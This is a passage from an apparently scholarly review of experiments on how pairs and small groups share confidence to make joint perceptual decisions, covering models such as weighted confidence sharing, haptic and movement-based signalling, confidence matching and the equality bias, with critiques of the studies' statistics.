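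This happens because the task mixes easy and hard trials. In the earlier example of dots that drift left or right, the motion always had the same strength, so a calibrated probability contained everything a partner needed, and two people could combine their probabilities perfectly by adding their log odds. When the target's strength varies, the same probability can come from different combinations of signal and noise.

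Ben and Anna could still solve the problem without reporting what they saw. Migdał and colleagues show that the best rule is to decide by the sign of s₁z₁ + s₂z₂, which weights each person's confidence (z) by their sensitivity (s). Ben is half as sensitive as Anna, so his confidence should count half as much. To use this rule, they would have to know how sensitive each of them is, which they could learn from feedback over many trials.

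These calculations bear on whether explicit confidence evolved for sharing. Someone betting on her own answer needs only the probability that she is right, which she can work out from *x*/σ. Her partner also needs to know how noisy her vision is. If people communicate only this ratio, they are using a quantity better suited to judging one's own answer than to combining it with someone else's. This does little harm when partners are about equally good, and partners who know each other well could correct for it.

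### Four experiments

Bahrami and colleagues tested the models in four experiments with between 11 and 15 pairs each.

| Experiment | Pairs | Compared with the better member | Compared with weighted confidence sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk and feedback | 15 | Better: t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001 | No significant difference |
| 2. Talk and feedback, with noise added for neither person | 11 | Better: t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007 | No significant difference |
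| 2. The same, with noise added for both | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03 | No significant difference |
| 2. The same, with noise added for one | 11 | No significant difference: t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54 | No significant difference |
| 3. Choices and feedback, no talk | 14 | No significant difference: t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85 | Worse: t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001 |
| 4. Talk, no feedback | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022 | No significant difference: t(10) = 1.16, p = 0.27 |

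In the first experiment, the weaker member of each pair was more than half as sensitive as the stronger one. The pairs did better than their better members, so they were not tossing coins or deferring to the better observer. But the results fitted both sharing models, which make nearly the same prediction for people this similar in sensitivity.

To separate them, Bahrami and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they secretly added visual noise to the images for one person, both or neither, at random on each trial. When only one person's images were noisy, the pairs no longer beat their better members, and they did much worse than direct signal sharing predicted (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001). When one person was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

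They also plotted collective benefit against the ratio of the weaker member's slope to the stronger one's. Weighted confidence sharing predicts a straight line whose slope and intercept are both 0.71. The fitted line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74.

This match is impressive for a model with no adjustable parameters, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The 44 points on the plot came from only 11 pairs. The better member's slope is also the denominator on both axes, so any error in measuring it moves a point up and right or down and left, which tends to create an upward trend by itself. Many of the most unequal cases showed a loss, but on average, pairs with one noisy partner showed neither a gain nor a significant loss.

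Small samples also limit what we can conclude from a model's fit. The evidence for weighted confidence sharing is largely that tests found no difference between its predictions and the pairs' performance. With 11 pairs, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the differences across pairs. The tests could easily have missed moderate departures from the model.

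Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have communicated both signal and noise and then combined them badly. They think this unlikely because they never saw a pair discuss the two separately.

### Unequal partners who could have known better

In the second experiment, the noise moved between partners at random, so neither could learn when to defer. This may explain why the pairs failed with unequal images. In their 2012 paper, Bahrami and colleagues tested 15 new pairs without this problem. They identified the less sensitive member of each pair and gave that person noisy images on all 128 trials. After every trial, both people saw who had been right.

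These pairs did significantly worse than their better members (t(14) = −2.34, p = 0.03), even though they had the feedback they needed to discover that they would do better by ignoring the less accurate partner. The result did not differ significantly from the prediction of weighted confidence sharing, so it supports the model in the range where the model predicts that deciding together does harm. It also shows that the pairs did not follow Migdał and colleagues' rule, which requires partners to weight each other's confidence by past accuracy. Bahrami and colleagues suspect that people who talk face to face tend to treat each other's opinions as equally reliable.

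A different comparison suggests that people do correct a little for unequal ability. *Does interaction matter?* compared pairs who decided together with a rule that simply took the more confident member's answer. The pairs and the rule were equally accurate when the members were about equally reliable, but the pairs did better when they were not. Under weighted confidence sharing there should be no difference, because in that model a pair follows its more confident member. The members seem to have judged how far they could trust each other's confidence, though not well enough to avoid a loss when one of them saw much worse than the other.

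### Talk, and talk about confidence

Shea and colleagues predict that partners do worse if they cannot tell each other how sure they are. Bahrami and colleagues came closest to testing this when they stopped 14 pairs from talking. These pairs gained nothing over their better members. But the partners also could not encourage each other, agree on a strategy or describe what they had seen, so being unable to share confidence may not explain the result.

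The procedure also differed when the silent partners disagreed. The computer picked one of them at random, and that person decided alone after seeing both choices.

This person still knew how sure she was herself, which should have been enough for a gain. In the earlier example, two people are each 90% sure on half of the questions and guessing on the other half. If the one who decides keeps her answer when she is sure and takes her partner's when she is guessing, she will be right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of questions. The pair achieves the same accuracy by sharing confidence, but here neither person has to report it.

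The same reasoning applies to the visual task. Suppose both people have the same slope, and the one who decides keeps her own answer when her signal is more than about 0.8 standard deviations from zero and otherwise takes her partner's. The pair's slope is then 1.30 times that of either member, compared with 1.41 times if they share confidence fully. If one person is 70% as sensitive as the other and each uses the best cut-off, the pair's slope exceeds the better member's by about 13%, compared with 20% for confidence sharing.

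So the silent pairs could have gotten most of the benefit through private metacognition and exchanging choices. Either they failed to use their own doubt as a reason to defer, or they did use it and the sample was too small to show the gain. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a pair has to communicate confidence to benefit from it. A better test would compare pairs who can discuss everything except how sure they are with pairs who can discuss only how sure they are.

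The pairs in the first experiment seem to have talked mainly about confidence. Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) analysed their conversations. As Bahrami and colleagues summarise the findings, partners often said how sure they were, usually in everyday phrases about having seen the target clearly or not having been so sure. A pair began to use a numerical scale in only one of 30 sessions. When one partner talked about what he had seen, the other tended to talk about seeing too. As the sessions went on, partners said less and settled on a few phrases that they reused.

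Two people may mean different things by "fairly sure", and a shared set of phrases would help with this problem, which the weighted confidence sharing model assumes does not arise. Heyes and colleagues would also expect partners to share phrases if people learn from one another how to broadcast confidence. But the task gave the partners little to discuss besides confidence. They had seen a flash lasting less than a tenth of a second, and neither could offer a reason for an answer beyond how it had looked. Confidence might take up much less of the conversation in a decision that involves arguments or different pieces of knowledge.

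In the fourth experiment, pairs gained from talking without ever learning who was right. Bahrami and colleagues reported in 2012 that pairs without feedback gained nothing at first, but with practice caught up with pairs who received it. They suggest that a partner's confidence can replace the missing feedback. Someone whose partner confidently disagrees has some evidence that she was wrong, and can learn from it. This would give explicit confidence a social use in the many situations where people learn the outcome of a decision too late or never.

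### Statistical and social gains

Two people may outperform one simply because they make two judgments instead of one. Even the average of one person's repeated estimates can be more accurate than any single estimate, because some of the errors cancel out. The gain from confidence also does not require interaction, since Koriat obtained one by taking the more confident answer from people who never interacted.

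Brennan and Enns looked for a gain that could come only from working together. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, they had people search a picture of more than 80 objects, both alone and with a friend, and report whether it contained none, one or two of four possible targets. Participants rarely made mistakes, so Brennan and Enns analysed how long the searches took.

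Brennan and Enns found that pairs searching together were faster than two independent searchers could be, and that closer friends gained more. Suppose each of two people finishes within three seconds on 20% of trials. If they work separately and the pair gives whichever answer comes first, the pair can finish within three seconds on at most 40% of trials. If the pair does so more often, working together changed how at least one of them searched.

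This is good evidence that interaction can add to the statistical advantage of having two people, but not that sharing confidence does. Two friends could beat the limit by each searching half of the picture, which needs coordination but no metacognition. The link with friendship is also only a correlation, and close friends may differ from other pairs in many ways.

Confidence is especially useful to pairs because, as *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* points out, they cannot rely on a majority. In Migdał and colleagues' formulas, two equally good observers who share confidence achieve a slope 41% higher than if they vote and break ties with a coin toss. For three observers, the advantage is only about 15%, because a majority vote already raises the slope to 1.5 times that of a single member. In very large groups, it is about 25%.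 If early humans made most of their joint decisions in groups of three or more, they could have gained a great deal by counting opinions, and the pressure to communicate confidence would have been weaker than the experiments with pairs suggest.

### Repeating the experiment

The largest repetition of the original task, *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* (Haller, Bang and colleagues, 2018), tested pairs of male friends and analysed 18 pairs aged 8 to 13 and 16 pairs aged 14 to 17. Both groups gained as much from working together as the adults tested in 2010, and reached the level that weighted confidence sharing predicts. The researchers had expected both groups to do worse together than adults, even after allowing for how well each person could see. In the younger group, joint answers were right 76% of the time and individual answers 70%. The only sign of immaturity in this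 group's joint decisions was that they got worse over the session, although the boys' individual performance did not.

Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020), in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, got a less encouraging result in their first experiment, which used the same kind of task. The members of seven student pairs saw each other's confidence ratings but could not talk. The pairs were right on 77% of trials with the ratings, while without the ratings the better members were right on 78% and the worse members on 72%. Neither individual score differed significantly from the joint score. Pairs with more similar members tended to gain more, but not significantly (p = 0.37). Hsieh and colleagues consider the result consistent with the 2010 findings because the pairs with the most similar members did gain. With only seven pairs, all of them fairly similar, the experiment could hardly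 have confirmed or refuted them.

*Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* reports the same effect of similarity in groups of two and three searching a display together, and cites earlier work that found it in pairs jointly controlling a movement. But this pattern is poor evidence that people share confidence. Even if a pair settles every disagreement by flipping a coin, its performance gets closer to that of its better member as the two become more alike, because the pair's slope is the average of its members' slopes. The finding that similar pairs outperform their better member does support confidence sharing.

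The evidence also comes from a narrow range of people. The pairs in the first and third experiments of 2010 were men recruited at a Danish university who already knew each other, and Haller and colleagues tested only boys to match those samples. If Brennan and Enns are right that closer friends gain more from working together, experiments with friends may overestimate how much strangers would gain.

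### Whether better judges of themselves gain more

Haller and colleagues' result counts slightly against the coordination hypothesis. They cite work by Weil and colleagues, who used the same basic task and found that people keep getting better at judging their own performance throughout adolescence. If the benefit of deciding together depended closely on that ability, the youngest pairs should have gained less than adults. But Haller and colleagues did not measure how well their own participants judged their performance.

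Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, measured metacognition in 16 pairs of men who knew each other. They adjusted the contrast of the target for each person after each run of right or wrong answers, so that everyone was right about 71% of the time and differences in eyesight wouldn't be mistaken for differences in metacognition. Each man bet between 20 pence and £1 on his own answer. The two then saw each other's bets, talked, and agreed on a joint answer and a joint bet.

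Pescetelli and colleagues calculated each person's metacognitive sensitivity from the area under his type 2 ROC curve and averaged it within each pair. Pairs with higher averages gained more from deciding together (r = 0.59, p = 0.01).

The most direct evidence from these experiments that explicit metacognition helps people decide together is this one correlation from 16 pairs. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the correlation and the number of pairs runs from about 0.13 to 0.84, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Pescetelli and colleagues also measured the gain over the average member, which is an easier standard than the better member, although the difference matters less here because everyone was about equally accurate. Nobody assigned people to have good or poor metacognition, so something else about the men, such as how carefully they attended to the task,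 could explain both results.

Men who were better at judging their own answers earned more in total (r = 0.36), and part of their earnings came from bets on those answers. We would also expect this if metacognition had evolved for managing oneself.

The man who bet more on a given trial had more influence on the joint decision. The pairs did not give more weight to the better judge, and the man who had earned more so far, if anything, lost influence as the session went on. Pescetelli and colleagues calculated that the pairs would have been right about as often if they had simply adopted the answer with the higher bet instead of talking. But the discussion did help the men to bet. They raised their stakes when they agreed, as they should have, and earned more than they would have by copying the higher bet.

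## Sharing confidence without words

Bahrami and colleagues' silent pairs gained nothing from working together, but besides being unable to talk, they had almost no other sign of each other's confidence. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) let silent pairs settle their disagreements by pushing on linked handles. If pushing works as well as talking, it is less certain that confidence must be explicit for a partner to use it well.

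### Two people on one handle

The task was again to say which of two displays contained the patch with higher contrast. The partners, who were not friends or colleagues, sat side by side with a curtain between them and wore headphones that played noise. Each answered alone by moving a handle to the left or right, and then both saw both answers. If they disagreed, motors linked the two handles so that they moved together and each person could feel how hard the other was pushing. The pair then had to bring the handles to one side and hold them still for a second. They had to keep their force, shown by a bar on the screen, below about 24 newtons so that nobody won by brute strength.

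Eighteen pairs did 128 trials each. Pezzulo and colleagues excluded one pair because one member systematically gave way to the other. The remaining pairs disagreed on 850 of their 2,176 trials.

When the weaker member was more than 0.4 times as sensitive as the stronger one, pairs did better than their better member (t(13) = 3.94, p < 0.001). More unequal pairs did worse than their better member (t(4) = −9.89, p < 0.0001). The weighted confidence sharing model predicts both results. Plotting collective benefit against the members' relative sensitivity gave a line with a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.66. This line was close to both the model's prediction and the line for the pairs who talked in 2010, so the model describes pushing and talking about equally well.

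The samples are small, though, and the trial counts imply that only four of the pairs were very unequal. If these are ordinary paired tests, the degrees of freedom imply two more pairs than the study analysed, so the exact p-values may be unreliable.

Pairs who pushed also settled disagreements quickly, in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 13.9 seconds for pairs who talked. This is the basis for the claim that haptic pairs were five times faster. But the time for talking comes from five pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' experiment, which used different people and equipment. Neither study put anyone under time pressure, and people who are free to talk may take longer than they need.

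### What the handle adds up

Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that the partners shared their confidence implicitly, through the timing and force of their movements. The person who moved first got their way in about two-thirds of disagreements, and peak force predicted the outcome in 72% of them. The pushes were gentle, with peak force averaging 0.75 newtons for winners and 0.43 for losers. Once a handle had moved 5% of the way to one side, the pair chose that side 88.5% of the time.

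Nobody asked the participants how confident they were. Pezzulo and colleagues infer that speed and force expressed confidence because the model fits the data, and because earlier studies found that people respond faster when they are more confident.

A simpler explanation is that the partners hardly communicate at all. Suppose each person pushes towards her own answer with a force proportional to *z*, the perceived signal divided by its noise. The linked handles then move in the direction given by the sign of z₁ + z₂. Pairs follow the same rule in weighted confidence sharing, but here neither person has to work out how sure the other is, because the machine adds the two forces. The same would happen if a helmsman and a lookout each had a hand on the tiller and the boat turned towards the firmer push.

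Pezzulo and colleagues argue that the pairs did more than follow whoever moved first or pulled harder. Their evidence is that joint decisions took more than three times as long as individual ones, which suggests negotiation. But two people pushing in opposite directions may take longer to move a handle even if neither pays attention to the other. A better test would let one person feel the other's push without linking the handles, then have her decide alone. If the pairs still beat their better members, she must have interpreted the push.

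Even if the machine did the combining, the experiment is still a counterexample to Shea and colleagues' assumption that automatic processes cannot draw on signals from two brains, because a physical link can combine what the two brains produce. Early humans would have had such a link when carrying a carcass together, but not when one of them was up a tree looking for game.

### Movements that others can only see

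In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) tested people who were not physically linked. Groups of two, three or four students sat around a touchscreen, behind cardboard barriers that hid everything but their arms. Four striped patches appeared for half a second, one of them tilted differently from the others. Each student privately entered which patch was different and how sure they were, from 1 to 4. Then each student dragged a small circle towards one of the four corners of the screen, and the trial ended when all the circles were in the same corner.

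The 44 groups analysed were about 11 percentage points more accurate than their average member, but about 5 points less accurate than their best member. Only 11 groups beat their best member, and groups whose members were more alike in accuracy were not significantly more likely to gain. The best member is hard to beat because whoever scores highest on 64 trials has probably also been lucky. Joint decisions improved in the second half of the session but individual accuracy did not, so the students seem to have learned to use one another's movements.

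Groups were more likely to adopt a student's answer if that student had stated higher confidence, started moving sooner, or moved faster in the first second. On about 35% of trials, groups of three adopted an answer that only one member had chosen. With four options, all three members could have chosen differently, so this figure does not show that one confident person regularly overruled two who agreed.

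Coucke and colleagues also used the area under the type 2 ROC curve to measure how well movements separated right answers from wrong ones. For the confidence ratings, this area was about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Speed towards the preferred corner was also better than chance for most of the first five seconds in pairs and the first six in larger groups. Distance from that corner was better than chance throughout the trial, while speed relative to the other members was never better than chance.

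The later measurements are poor evidence that people communicated confidence. The average trial lasted only 3.7 seconds, and Coucke and colleagues filled in the rest of the ten-second window with each circle's final position. Late in the window, distance mostly shows whether the group had adopted a student's answer, and groups adopted right answers more often than wrong ones. Speed at the very start is better evidence, because the others had little time to influence it.

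People whose ratings separated right from wrong answers well did not have significantly more informative movements. This could mean that movements and ratings draw on different information. But Rahnev found such individual scores unreliable even with far more trials, so 64 trials could easily miss a real relationship.

The haptic pairs did better, perhaps because they already knew each other's answers and could use the handle just to settle which one to follow. On the touchscreen, the same movement had to show which corner someone preferred, how sure they were, and whether they were giving in. The touchscreen also did not add people's movements together. Coucke and colleagues did have groups control one large circle together, which would have been closer to the haptic experiment, but they discarded those recordings because they had so many faults.

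### Betting on a memory

If explicit confidence is less accurate than the confidence people act on, that would be a reason to doubt that it is best for sharing. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference. In an online experiment, 204 people heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, another. They then said whether the two were the same and rated their confidence in the answer. Before the second sequence, 100 of them said whether they remembered the first, and the other 104 chose a bet. With the safe bet, they gained one point for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. With the risky bet, they gained two points for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one.

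The two groups were equally accurate, but the group that placed bets had higher metacognitive efficiency than the group that made statements. Nagamura and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that implicit metacognition serves a person's own behaviour while explicit metacognition serves communication. They suggest that putting a belief into words adds a step at which errors can occur.

However, the groups did not answer the same question. Someone can remember a tune well and still misjudge whether the next one matches it. The bettors had to predict whether their answer would be right, which is also what the efficiency measure scores. The payoffs are also odd, because someone who only wanted points would have bet high every time. If *p* is the chance of being right, the risky bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average and the safe one *p* points, so the risky bet is better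 whenever *p* is above 50%. A person choosing between two answers should never expect to do worse than that. People bet low at least partly because the instructions told them not to stick to one option, or because they disliked losses, an explanation that Nagamura and colleagues could not rule out.

The ratings that people gave after answering are even harder to explain by implicitness. Both groups stated these ratings explicitly, on the same scale, yet the bettors' ratings were also more efficient. Betting may have made people think harder about how likely they were to be right, which would have improved their explicit metacognition. The experiment also had no partners, so it does not show whether a bet would have been more useful to a partner than a stated rating.

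### Leaks and messages

Pezzulo and colleagues call communication explicit when people speak or display a rating. Shea and colleagues, and Heyes and colleagues, instead call a state of mind explicit when it is conscious and in working memory. By this definition, a man who pushes hard because he knows he saw the target clearly is using explicit metacognition without saying anything. Heyes and colleagues accept that people can communicate explicit confidence in this way, but leave open whether someone needs language to have it. Some of the pairs analysed in *Does interaction matter?* decided without speaking, but could see each other's confidence ratings.

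The participants in these experiments could easily have become aware of their confidence. The haptic pairs had answered privately and seen that they disagreed before they pushed, and Coucke and colleagues' students had just rated how sure they were. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, observers watched videos and estimated a person's confidence from how long a reaching movement took, and their estimates correlated with that person's own ratings. Since the person could report the confidence, the correlation does not show that the movement expressed anything unconscious.

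Speech provides better evidence that people leak information about whether they are right. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, had people name a word that had flashed very briefly and then rate their confidence. Their voices carried information about their accuracy beyond what they knew themselves, though decoding from this information alone reached only 60%. Loudness was more closely related to accuracy, while pitch and speed of speech were more closely related to stated confidence. Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, found the same division when 40 people recalled the English for Lithuanian words. In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025), by contrast, how soon and how fast people spoke predicted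 accuracy beyond their ratings.

These studies' findings differ on which features of the voice reveal accuracy, but all suggest that a listener could learn something the speaker cannot report. Wilschut and colleagues propose that loudness changes automatically, whereas speakers alter their pitch and speed more deliberately to signal confidence. But their participants sat alone with a microphone, so any signalling must have been a habit.

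The haptic experiment does count against the idea that people have to *talk* about their confidence to benefit from sharing it. Shea and colleagues come close to that idea when they say that explicit metacognition can coordinate people partly because it is in verbal form. Their prediction about partners who cannot talk about how sure they are now seems to need limiting to partners who also have no other good way to convey it. Even this narrower conclusion depends on comparing separate studies, because Pezzulo and colleagues did not test a group that talked.

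Still, words let people share confidence in many situations where pushing would not work. Pushing the handle could settle a disagreement because each of the two answers had its own direction and both people were there to push. A lookout who saw a gap in the rocks ten minutes ago cannot convey with a push that her memory of it is vague. Pezzulo and colleagues expect that open-ended decisions, such as those in legal proceedings, will be harder to make without speech. Talking may also help for reasons besides confidence. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, pairs who talked improved their accuracy more than pairs who only exchanged numerical ratings.

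### Adding a mental load

Experimenters could test whether a push signals confidence implicitly or explicitly by occupying the partners' working memory while they settle a disagreement, since mental load mainly disrupts explicit metacognition. If the signal is implicit, pairs on linked handles should do almost as well as before, while pairs who talk about their confidence should do worse. If it is explicit, both kinds of pair should do worse, and the force of a push should become a poorer guide to who is right. Neither Pezzulo and colleagues nor Coucke and colleagues added such a load.

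The load would have to begin after the private answers, or it could make people worse at seeing the target. It would also have to be demanding. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, people judged images while keeping a string of letters in mind and alphabetizing it. Longer strings made them worse at the visual task and at judging their own answers. But their metacognitive efficiency fell only when the letters needed a lot of rearranging, so just remembering a string of digits may be too easy.

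Asking for confidence ratings on the same trials would prompt people to make their confidence explicit, which the experiment needs to avoid. Experimenters could instead collect ratings on separate trials and check whether force still differs between right and wrong answers on the rest.

If pairs on linked handles did worse under load, this might be because controlling the handle takes working memory. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* found that a more complex task changed how evidence from people's movements related to their confidence. The experiment would also need people who push a handle alone under the same load. If their pushes became just as uninformative about their confidence, the load would have disrupted the link between confidence and movement even without a partner.

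## How pairs and groups miscommunicate confidence

When people put a feeling of confidence into words or numbers, their partners have to interpret it. If someone says she is "fairly sure," her partner has to work out how likely she is to be right when she says that. Two people pushing on handles don't have to interpret each other's pushes if the machine linking the handles adds up their forces.

Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, illustrates this mapping problem with two football referees who disagree about whether the ball crossed the goal line. If one of them habitually sounds surer, even without meaning to exaggerate, his opinion will win even when he is less likely to be right. Bang asked 154 people what probability they had in mind when they used four everyday phrases. On average, they gave "absolutely sure" the highest probability, followed by "sure",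 "pretty sure" and "not so sure", but the probability for each phrase varied widely from person to person.

An exact solution is hard to reach because each referee would need a lot of experience to learn how often the other is right at each level of confidence. Both are also adjusting at the same time, so each has to guess how the other interprets his words, which depends on the other's guess about him, and so on. Bahrami and colleagues mention two biases that make this worse. Speakers overestimate how clear they are, and listeners interpret what they hear from their own point of view.

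### A shortcut and its price

Bang proposes that people use a shortcut called confidence matching, in which partners bring their average stated confidence to a similar level and use the scale in a similar way.

In the first hypothetical case, the referees, Clara and David, are like the pair in the earlier example. Each sees half of the incidents clearly and is right about 90% of the time on those and 50% on the rest. Always following the same referee gives 70% accuracy, and following the surer one gives 80%. They can reach the 80% by matching. Each says "sure" about the incidents they see clearly and "unsure" about the others, and they toss a coin if they disagree but are equally sure.

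Now suppose Clara is the better referee. She is right about 95% of the incidents she sees clearly and 75% of the rest, while David is right about 70% and 50%. If they match, David's "sure" overrules Clara's "unsure", although she is more likely to be right. The pair's accuracy is the average over four equally common cases, in which both are sure, only Clara is, only David is, and neither is:

(82.5% + 95% + 70% + 62.5%) / 4 = 77.5%.

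| How the referees decide | Equal skill | Clara better |
|---|---|---|
| David always sounds surer | 70% | 60% |
| They match | 80% | 77.5% |
| They state accurate probabilities | 80% | 85% |
| They pick one referee at random to decide | 70% | 72.5% |

The equal pair does as well by matching confidence as by reporting it accurately. The unequal pair loses 7.5 points if it switches from accurate reporting to matching, but gains 17.5 if David dominated before the switch.

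### Matching in the laboratory

Bang had 30 pairs of male students in Tehran do the contrast task from *Optimally interacting minds*, with 160 trials alone and 160 together. A screen stopped them from communicating directly. Each student moved a marker up to six steps left or right of a midpoint. The side showed his answer, and the distance showed his confidence. When they worked together, the computer adopted the answer with the higher confidence, or picked one at random if they disagreed with equal confidence. It then showed them who had been right. A student could influence the joint decision only through his confidence, so he had good reason to notice how it compared with his partner's.

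Partners' average confidence levels were closer to each other when they worked together than when they worked alone (t(29) = 4.20, p < 0.001). After Bang adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between partners' averages was 0.69 when they worked together and 0.28 when they worked alone. A student's confidence also followed his partner's confidence on the previous trial, but only when they worked together.

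Partners matched each other's confidence without becoming equally accurate. Their accuracy differed by 7 percentage points when they worked together and 5 when they worked alone. Average confidence stayed at about 3 on the six-point scale, so they were not competing to sound surer. Another 15 pairs, in Oxford, were still matching after 384 trials, though slightly less on some measures, and a further 15 pairs matched on a continuous scale.

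To estimate how much accuracy pairs lose by matching their confidence, Bang modelled each person's perception as the target's contrast plus noise. Boundaries divided the range of possible signals into twelve intervals, one for each position of the marker. The boundaries followed from how often the person had used each position, so Bang fitted only the amount of noise. Moving the boundaries changes the confidence a simulated person reports but not what he sees, so Bang could calculate a pair's accuracy for different combinations of the two members' average confidence.

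In the model, equally accurate partners did best when their average confidence was the same, and unequal partners did best when the more accurate one was more confident. But the gap in real partners' confidence did not grow significantly with the gap in their accuracy (r = 0.16, p = 0.21), and pairs with similar accuracy came closer to the best performance possible in the model (r = 0.68, p < 0.001). Even a poor combination of confidence levels could do only limited damage, because the best and worst combinations of average confidence differed by only about 10 percentage points of accuracy for the most unequal pairs and 5 for the most similar.

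In another experiment, 38 people worked with four computer partners they believed were other participants. Two partners were right about 65% of the time and two about 79%. At each accuracy level, one partner sounded sure and the other unsure. The participants were right about 71% of the time when alone. As in the example of Clara and David, matching the partner's confidence improved joint accuracy when that confidence was misleading and reduced it when the confidence reflected the partner's accuracy. People matched more when it helped, so Bang concludes that they had some insight into when to do it.

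The table gives people's average confidence with each partner, calculated from Bang's figures for two groups of 19. Their average alone was 2.76.

| Partner's confidence | Less accurate partner | More accurate partner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.10 | 2.73 |
| High | 3.63 | 3.36 |

People were about 0.6 points more confident with a partner who sounded sure, and about 0.3 points more confident with a partner who was often wrong. So they took some account of who was better, which they could learn from the feedback after every trial, but they still copied their partner's confidence.

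### Feeling surer or only sounding surer

Someone who sounds surer after working with a confident partner may feel surer, or may just be reporting the same feeling differently. In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung call the first possibility informational matching, because the person treats the partner's confidence as evidence about how hard the task is. In normative matching, only the report changes, for a social reason such as giving both partners an equal say.

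In two online experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, people made simple visual judgements and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Each person worked with two computer partners. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged about 67% confidence and the other about 92%. In one session, the computer adopted the more confident answer and gave feedback after every trial, so people had a reason to adjust their reports but little to learn from the partner's confidence. In the other session, people got no feedback and made no joint decision. Friedemann and colleagues paid them for accurate answers and ratings.

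On a third of the trials, people did not see the partner's answer but could take a second, easier look at the images. The only drawback was the extra time. Friedemann and colleagues treated declining the second look as a sign of private confidence.

People stated higher confidence with the confident partner than with the hesitant one in both sessions, by about 5 points without feedback and 7.5 with joint decisions. These shifts are large, since people's confidence in their right and wrong answers differed by only about 5 points. In the session without feedback, people turned down the second look about as often with either partner at a given level of stated confidence, so their private confidence seemed to have shifted along with their reports. In the session with joint decisions, they turned it down more often with the hesitant partner at the same stated confidence, so they seemed to feel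 surer than they said.

The evidence that private confidence changed is weaker than the evidence that reported confidence did. Without feedback, people took more second looks with the hesitant partner, but the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10). The contrast between the two sessions was significant only in the first experiment. Friedemann and colleagues report p < 0.01 for this contrast, but their F statistic, 4.8 with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The sessions also differed in feedback, payment and joint decisions, so it is unclear which mattered.

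Confidence matching changed how sure people sounded overall, but not how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which measures this metacognitive sensitivity, was 0.66 with both partners in the first experiment and 0.67 with both in the second.

Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, looked for physical signs of a change in private confidence. In two studies, 12 and 15 participants judged which way dots were drifting while working with computer partners. With a confident partner, participants were more confident and responded faster, but were no more accurate. Their pupils were also smaller between trials. Esmaily and colleagues take this as a sign that participants felt less uncertain, though they acknowledge that pupils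 also respond to effort, surprise and arousal.

This is hard to reconcile with Friedemann and colleagues' results. Esmaily and colleagues also gave feedback and adopted the more confident answer, conditions in which Friedemann and colleagues found that only reported confidence changed. Either pupil size reflected something other than confidence, or people's decisions about whether to take a second look were too crude a measure to detect the change.

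Esmaily and colleagues also built a model of how matching could arise in the brain. Two groups of simulated neurons accumulate evidence for "left" and "right" while inhibiting each other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. Confidence is the average difference between the two groups' activity while the dots are visible. The partner's confidence enters as an extra input that favours neither direction, so it can speed up a decision without adding information about the dots. This would explain why people became faster but not more accurate. When two such models exchanged confidence, they matched each other. In the participants' brain recordings, exchanging confidence also altered a signal linked to accumulating evidence.

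If the model is right, people could match their partner's confidence without deliberately thinking about the partner. But the participants could see explicit ratings, so they may have been aware of what they were doing.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Matching would do less harm if listeners allowed for differences in skill. If Clara and David learned from experience that her "unsure" answers are right more often than his "sure" ones, they could always follow her and be right 85% of the time, even on a matched scale. This is close to Migdał and colleagues' rule of weighting each person's confidence by their sensitivity.

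Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested whether people weight a partner's opinion according to the partner's skill. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China did a joint perceptual task, and the researchers compared the estimated weight each person gave to the partner's opinion with the best possible weight. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of how much they differed in skill. This equality bias persisted when people received explicit feedback about the difference in skill, and when they could earn money by making the joint decisions more accurate.

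The bias was consistent across three countries, so a local rule of politeness is unlikely to explain it, though people in all three may dislike telling a partner that his opinion counts for less. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. If so, payment may have failed to remove the bias only because people valued getting along more than the money.

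In their 2012 paper, Bahrami and colleagues tested whether conversation was the problem. They had another 15 pairs communicate by moving a marker along a line instead of talking, and again added visual noise to one partner's images. Frith reports that unequal ability no longer hurt these pairs' performance, but that partners of similar ability gained less with the marker than by talking.

Talking cannot be the only cause of these problems. Bang's students matched their confidence without speaking, and in Pezzulo and colleagues' experiment, very unequal pairs did worse than their better member although they communicated only by pushing. Sharing a vocabulary for confidence may also help. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs whose language for confidence became more alike gained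 more accuracy from working together.

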